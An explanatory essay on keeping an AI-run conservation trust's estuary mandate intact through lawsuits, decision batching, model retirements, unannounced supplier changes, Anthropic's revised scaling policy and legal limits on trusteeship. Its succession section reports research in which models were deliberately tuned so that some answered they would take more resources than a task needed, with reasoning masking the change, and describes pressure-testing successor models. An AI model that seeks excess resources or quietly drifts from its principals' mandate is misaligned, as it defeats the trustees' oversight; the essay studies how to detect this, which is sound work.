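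An injunction is a court order that can stop work while a case continues. Judges usually ask how strong the case is, whether money could repair the harm, and who would suffer more from waiting. The trust acting for the snail has a strong argument on the second point. The obstacle is often financial, because an English court may require the trust to promise to compensate the company for the delay if the trust eventually loses. A trust with £2 million could not safely make that promise against a £50 million project. American courts have often asked environmental groups for only a nominal bond, which leaves more of the cost of delay with the developer. An automatic standstill avoids this problem, but it holds up projects that nobody has good reason to oppose.

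### Deciding in batches

Financial markets offer a well-studied example of rules that reward speed for its own sake. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, 2015) examined two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moved, traders raced to buy or sell the other before its price caught up. As traders got faster, the typical length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut a signal's round trip between the cities by three milliseconds.

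The race exists because exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting all orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them together at a single price. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster would benefit only from news that arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, about 0.1 percent of the time. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete on price.

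A council could likewise collect every proposal for the estuary and decide on them together once a year. Washington State already has a similar rule for local land-use plans. With some exceptions, its cities and counties can amend these plans only once a year, and they must consider the proposed amendments together to see their combined effect. This would help on the estuary if four companies each wanted ten of its forty hectares of mud for a quay, because the council would consider all four quays at once.

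But the comparison with stock markets fails in several ways. Traders race one another for the same bargain, while the port company's advantage comes from trying repeatedly. The proposed market would hold ten auctions a second, so it wouldn't limit repetition. A stock auction also works because traders bid money and can usually reverse a bad trade at some cost, whereas the snail can't bid and its loss can't be undone.

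Batching reduces the risk from repeated decisions only if it leaves fewer separate chances to make a mistake. If the council received fifty applications in March and judged each independently, with a 2 percent chance of error each time, the mud would face the same risk as before. To lower that risk, the council would have to set a limit for the whole estuary first and then choose among the proposals that stayed within it. mySociety mentions that the British Academy ranks applications and then chooses partly at random among those above a certain score. This saves effort with grants, but if every proposed quay needed the same ten hectares, the mud there would be buried whichever one won the lottery.

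One large decision may also attract more lobbying than five small ones. Five separate challenges, each with a 2 percent risk, carry a combined yearly risk of 9.6 percent. If a heavily contested annual hearing were more likely than that to go wrong, the mud would be safer with the five separate challenges.

### What waiting costs

Every remedy that delays a harmful project can also delay a useful one. In the earlier example of the quay and the mud, a wrong approval would destroy £60 million of mud but create a quay worth £50 million, for a net loss of £10 million. Replacing five decisions a year with one would cut the yearly risk of a wrong approval from 9.6 to 2 percent, which is worth about £760,000 in the first year. But projects would wait six months on average for the next decision. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, that delay would reduce the value of a good £50 million project by about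 £850,000. On these figures, deciding only once a year would do more harm than good if it held up even one such project a year.

The result would be different if the mandate forbade the snail's extinction instead of putting a price on the mud, which is a reason to reserve the slow procedure for irreparable losses. If the company were less patient than the trust, waiting would also improve the trust's bargaining position, so the trust might be tempted to ask for a standstill when it only wanted better terms.

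Delay can itself cause lasting damage. If the quay would be used to assemble offshore wind turbines, a year's delay might hold up a 500-megawatt wind farm. At 40 percent of capacity, the farm would produce about 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year. If this replaced gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the delay would add about 700,000 tonnes to the atmosphere. At the German Environment Agency's figure of €300 a tonne, the damage would be about €210 million, and much of it would fall on people not yet born.

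The repeated-challenge model applies to the wind farm too. If twenty separate lawsuits each had a 5 percent chance of stopping it, the farm would have only a 36 percent chance of going ahead. Cheap AI-written objections could block more projects this way, including some that would benefit future generations or nature.

Delays also hurt restoration. With loss and restoration rates of 2 percent, half of the marsh stays intact in the long run. If permit delays halved the restoration rate, the intact share would fall to a third. California has exempted qualifying restoration projects from its main environmental review law since 2021, and the estuary's council could likewise let the trust replant marsh without waiting for the annual window.

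Most projects may not need the slow procedure. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions in its American dataset used the lightest form of environmental review, meant for types of action that normally have no significant effect. Larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to receive a fuller review. Some agencies also study a whole region or type of project first and then examine only what is different about each proposal. The resulting "tiered" statements took less time than standard ones but are still rare for clean energy. On the estuary, one thorough study could identify where a quay would endanger the snails, and the council could then decide quickly on proposals for the other sites.

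Removing the public's chance to respond also saves time. In 2026 the US Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80 percent of its rules for environmental reviews, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Interior Department revokes environmental regulations established to protect public lands* (2026). The Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, said people had used the reviews to block energy, infrastructure and conservation projects. Wendy Park, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, said the public might not know about some mines or logging projects before they are approved. If a trust doesn't know about a project before approval, a faster AI system won't help it object in time.

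A public agent might make a better compromise possible. If it could check an application against forty years of surveys in a day, the trust might accept a consultation of two weeks instead of six for anything reversible. The trust's neighbours would still need time to read the plans themselves, so the council would have to give them the trust's findings early or keep the longer period for people who don't use AI.

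## How could a mandate outlast the AI system, the supplier and the government behind it?

Rules that slow down planning decisions don't slow the turnover of AI models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had removed it from ChatGPT by 13 February 2026, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. It released GPT-5.1 in November and removed it on 11 March, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quartz (2026) reported that when a version of GPT-5.5 became the default in May, paying subscribers could keep its predecessor for only three more months.

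The estuary trust would probably connect its own software directly to a model, and models stay available for longer that way. OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy gives customers at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. The average European public procurement took slightly more than three months in 2021, so a large agency given three months' notice could lose its model before it had bought another.

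If the trust replaced its model every two years, it would use fifty in a century. The mandate therefore has to exist outside the models, in law, in the trust's records and in tests that the trustees can run on each new model.

### What a new model inherits

The obvious way to pass a mandate to a new model is to give it the old one's instructions and files. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested whether an agent behaves the same after such a swap in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). They wrote a description of an office assistant that follows rules strictly, and a short memory of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. They loaded both into three open models from different developers and gave the models decisions to make in 12 regulated fields. Before each decision, they asked how the model would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and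 afterwards they challenged its decision.

Every model Kang and colleagues tested promised to comply, but over 5,760 runs, some swaps changed what the agent did under pressure, while others made no measurable difference. The description and memory files made one model much more compliant and hardly affected the other two. The trustees would therefore learn little by asking a new model whether it would respect the mandate. They would have to pressure it to give up mudflat and count the hectares it conceded. But the study used the same short, general files in every field, and a mandate written for one estuary might carry over better to a new model.

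A theory by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, supports that hope. In their model, the position an AI representative takes is, on average, a mixture:

position = w × principal's view + (1 − w) × model's default view

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the principal supplies more information. Suppose the trustees want to keep 30 hectares of mud, and the old model would keep 20 by default. With a vague mandate and a w of 0.5, the request is for 25 hectares. If the next model's default is 10 hectares, the request falls to 20, even though the mandate is unchanged. With a detailed mandate and a w of 0.9, the same swap lowers the request only from 29 hectares to 28. In the theory, complete information would be infinitely expensive, so some of the default always remains. The same files also seem to influence some models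 more than others, according to results from Kang and colleagues.

The trust's records also have to survive each change. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, compared several ways of storing an agent's history, using 48 invented histories and two small open models. Facts in a fixed format, such as a project and its deadline, worked equally well whichever model had recorded them. Notes that a model had written in its own words were less dependable. When the models swapped notes, one model's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and the other's fell by about 13. The notes fell short mostly because the model writing them had left out facts.

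Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the inherited notes. They never restored the new model to 90 percent of its normal performance without the original history, but with it they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one of the directions they tested. The trust should therefore keep its original surveys and letters, even if an AI system has summarised them well.

### Changes that nobody announces

A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 that used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, the balance had reversed. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*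 that OpenAI can assign that name to updated versions. The change was an improvement, but anyone still relying on the August tests in October would have been wrong about the system they were using.

Choosing a fixed version of a model helps keep its behaviour stable, though perhaps not completely. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one part of a model's bias halved within seven weeks under an unchanged version name, while a related measurement stayed the same to three decimal places. The cause is unknown. Suppliers can change the software that runs a model as well as the model itself. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a fixed version of GPT-4o in May and in none of the eight in June. The study attributes the change to an unannounced update,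 but this is an inference from one small case.

Ordinary tests can miss an important change in an AI system's behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked questions such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed. One model, which can reason before it answers, seemed unaffected with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone. An officer who switched off reasoning to save money could therefore end up with an agent that behaved differently from the one the trust had tested. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, and it is unclear whether reasoning would mask them as much in larger models.

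### A succession procedure

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that organisations treat each model update as a new product. The organisation writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks any update that falls below a set standard. Grouping the tests matters because a good overall score can hide one serious failure. The researchers ran a small trial by hand, using 25 programming tasks on seven Claude models. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but a model's output also varies by chance.

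For the estuary, the procedure could have five steps.

1. The trustees publish the mandate, including every limit, price and discount rate and the reason for each.
2. They build a file of perhaps 300 cases. Some are real applications from the past forty years, and others are invented to cover threats that have not yet arisen. Each case has the trustees' answer and their reasons.
3. They run the old model through the file twice to see how much its answers vary by chance. Then they run the new one, with reasoning on and off, while someone presses it to concede.
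4. A human guardian reads every case in which the new model departed from the trustees' answer, and approves or rejects the model. A single approval of an irreversible loss is enough for rejection.
5. The trust publishes the model's version and settings, the answers that changed and the guardian's reasons. It repeats the test every month in case the supplier has altered something.

The cases are included because no written rule covers everything. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who look at how earlier courts applied a rule before applying it to new facts. Each decision, with its reasons, then guides the next. Similarly, a new model could learn from a file of cases what the trustees meant by "serious harm", which a definition alone might not make clear.

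Step 4 should compare each new model with the trustees' answers, because small losses add up if each model only has to resemble the last one. If every new model settled for 2 percent less mud than the one before, a demand for 30 hectares would shrink to about 11 after fifty replacements, although no single change would look alarming. The trustees will sometimes want to correct an old answer, perhaps because the new model has shown them a mistake. They should do this at a separate time, with separate notice and reasons. Otherwise they could make any model pass by rewriting the cases it failed.

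Developers train models on public text, so if all the cases were published, a future model might recognise them and give the expected answers without applying the mandate to anything new. The port company could also study the cases for weaknesses. An outside auditor could keep a third of them secret, release those after each test and write replacements.

Even with better questions, a small set of tests can't rule out rare mistakes. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. For the mud to have a good chance of lasting a century, the rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 4,700. Showing that would take about 14,000 independent cases without a mistake, and six versions of the same question don't count as six cases. The tests can reject a bad successor, but the trust would still need an officer and a simple check on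 hectares for every agreement.

### A supplier that serves both sides

A solicitor acting for the port company would normally have to refuse the trust's case against it, but AI suppliers routinely sell the same model to both sides. Even if the supplier keeps its customers' data apart, the company could give that model the trust's published mandate and test a thousand offers on it before sending the one most likely to succeed. The trust can reduce this risk by keeping its negotiating instructions private and publishing only its limits and reasons.

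The supplier may also have more to gain from the port company than from a small charity, which can affect the trust's agent even if nobody sabotages it. If business customers prefer an agent that closes deals quickly, the supplier may train its next model to be more accommodating, and the trust's agent will become more accommodating too.

Suppliers can withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding software company Windsurf's direct access to its models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A conservation trust is unlikely to lose access over a commercial rivalry, but it might lose it because its contract is unprofitable or because the supplier no longer wants to run the cheap model it depends on. Its best protection is a second model, from another supplier, that has already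 passed the succession test. A contract could also guarantee notice of changes, though a trust with two part-time officers would probably have to join other public bodies to get such terms.

The supplier's values are harder to replace, because they fill the gaps in any mandate. Morris and Peng compare Ecuador's constitution with the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. People in Ecuador can enforce the rights of nature in court, and judges upheld those rights in nine of at least twelve cases between 2008 and 2016. Anthropic writes and enforces its own principles, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge them. If the trust switches to another company's model, it will get that company's principles instead.

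### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also change the promises it makes about itself. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

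Anthropic (2026) did not mention the pause when it announced the new version, but it gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove them dangerous, and longer studies finished only after stronger models had appeared. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

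Anthropic replaced the old structure with public goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", risk reports every three to six months, and outside review in some circumstances. It argues that the policy had achieved a lot, including similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. An honest revision may be better than a promise that the company expects to break or to reinterpret so that it no longer applies.

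Critics object because the promise had seemed firm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0.

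The port company might make a promise with the same weaknesses, such as to stop dredging if the snails decline seriously. Suppose that a few years later the counts are ambiguous, a rival port has a deeper channel, and the company concludes that stopping alone would only send the ships elsewhere. It could sincerely give each of these as a reason to keep dredging. The trust should therefore ask in advance for a numerical threshold and a counting method, and have the council put both into the dredging licence, so that the company can't release itself from the promise.

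### Open and publicly owned models

If the trust runs an open model on its own computers, the supplier can't silently change or withdraw it. The trust will still eventually want to replace it with a better one. *The Moving Target*, an audit of four families of open models over three generations each, found that scores on trustworthiness tests changed between generations by much more than chance would explain. Replacing an open model therefore requires the same succession test, but the trust can choose when to hold it.

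A public body could also build the model. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Outsiders can examine what went into it, which they can't do with most commercial models. Apertus was less capable than the leading commercial systems of the time.

| Source of the model | Who can change or withdraw it | Main danger for the mandate |
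|---|---|---|
| A company's hosted service | The company | Silent changes, retirement and other customers' interests |
| An open model on the trust's computers | The trust | Faults and ageing that the trust lacks the staff to fix |
| A public body's hosted service | The public body and whoever funds it | Political pressure and budget cuts |

A publicly owned model doesn't have to please commercial customers, but the government may want the quay as much as the port company does. A minister who controlled the model's budget could weaken the public agent without repealing any law, much as Brazil's government weakened enforcement while its satellites kept working. A public model would be safest if its makers released it for anyone to copy. If a later government closed the laboratory, the trust would still have the last good version and time to find a successor.

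A government can also leave the guardian's post empty, as Israel did with its commissioner. The mandate should specify what the AI system does while the post is empty. If the system kept negotiating, nobody would have clear authority to correct it, but if it shut down, the company could apply without opposition. A reasonable compromise is that it stops making offers but keeps reading applications, publishes any conflict with the mandate, and reports it to the charity regulator and the neighbours. Someone would have to pay for this in advance.

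### Who answers for the system

In English and American law, a trustee has to be a person or an organisation with legal personality, such as a company, so software can't be one. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether the law should allow it, and considered two main objections. An AI system could not compensate anyone for a breach of trust, though insurance might cover that. It might also fail when events the trust's founder had not foreseen required the trustee to decide whether following the instructions was still right. Today's models handle unexpected events far better than anything Solum could have tested, but the results of Kang and colleagues show why the second objection still has force, since a trustee's judgment should not depend on which model is running.

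In the United States, a 2024 Utah law forbids public authorities to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants and animals, among other things. Idaho passed a similar ban in 2022. In Utah, neither the estuary nor its AI representative could go to court in its own name. A charity still could, because it is already a legal person. It could also own the mudflats and use an AI system to look after them. These laws rule out the approach New Zealand took with the Whanganui River, but they leave the trust's plan largely intact.

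Liability stays with whoever uses the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the trustees should expect similar treatment if their system misstates a survey or accepts an offer by mistake. They might try to recover the loss from the supplier, but its standard contract will probably limit what it owes.

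That rule protects people who deal with the trust more than it protects the snail. If the system gave up mud for too little in return, a regulator or attorney general would need the trust's public record to find out.

### Rule by the dead

One objection to a mandate that survived every change of model, supplier and government is that people in 2120 would have to live under instructions from trustees who had died decades earlier. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and calculated that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the improvements the dead leave can justify the obligations they leave, and that regular expiry would make all rights uncertain.

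Old instructions can be unjust as well as inconvenient. Stephen Girard, a merchant who died in 1831, left a fortune for a Philadelphia school for poor white male orphans. The school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968, after years of litigation. Drafters can also make mistakes in good faith. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that people who make rules for the future don't know what the facts will be and haven't fully settled their own aims.

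Jefferson's principle also counts against the quay. Usufruct is the right to use something without damaging it, so the living may not use up the estuary. Approving the quay would bind people in 2120 more tightly than the mandate does, because they could repeal the mandate but not bring back the snail. This answers the objection only for irreversible losses, so it doesn't justify keeping a century-old rule about dredging noise.

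The simplest remedy is to give trustees discretion. They could lower the price on noise when dredgers become quieter, without asking anyone. But trustees who depend on the port company's donations could also use that discretion to give away the mud. Discretion is safer for decisions that their successors can reverse.

Courts can change a trust when its terms no longer work. Albert Barnes required his art collection to stay in a Philadelphia suburb exactly as he had arranged it. In 2004, with the foundation short of money, a judge allowed it to move to the city. The state's attorney general, who was supposed to protect the charity's purpose, had supported the move. A California court was stricter in 1986. Beryl Buck had left her estate to benefit Marin County, and a rise in the value of her oil shares turned about $10 million into several hundred million. The trustee wanted to spend some of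 it in poorer counties nearby, but the court refused because the trustee could still spend the money in Marin.

The Marin decision seems harsh on poor people in the neighbouring counties, but the same reasoning would protect the snail. Under it, a court could redirect the estuary trust if rising seas drowned the mudflats, but would refuse if the port company had merely found a more profitable use for them. English law makes a change easier to argue for, because it allows one when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property. In either country, the judge would need to hear from someone other than the trustees and the company.

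A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This gives every generation a say, but it also lets opponents end the rule by preventing a vote. The United States taxed oil and chemical companies to pay for cleaning up toxic sites, but those taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress did not fully restore them until 2022. If the estuary's mandate expired every 20 years and had a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it would have about a 66 percent chance of lasting a century.

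Periodic review can let living people reconsider a rule without the risk that it lapses, if the rule stays in force until they agree to change it. The international ban on mining in Antarctica works roughly like this. From 2048, any of the treaty's voting members can call a conference to review the ban, but it stays in force unless a large majority agrees on a change and binding rules for mining are in place. The arrangement is still untested, and a country that wanted to mine might withdraw if others blocked an amendment.

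The trust could review its prices, discount rate and survey methods every ten years, and let a simple majority of trustees change them. Removing the limit that protects the snail from extinction could require two separate votes several years apart, a public hearing and a court's consent. Those requirements would stop one tired board or one hostile government from removing it. The choice would still be hard if the people living behind the marsh one day needed a sea wall across the last of the mud. They would have to try moving the snails first, and might then decide, with good reason, that protecting their own homes mattered more than following instructions from people long dead.
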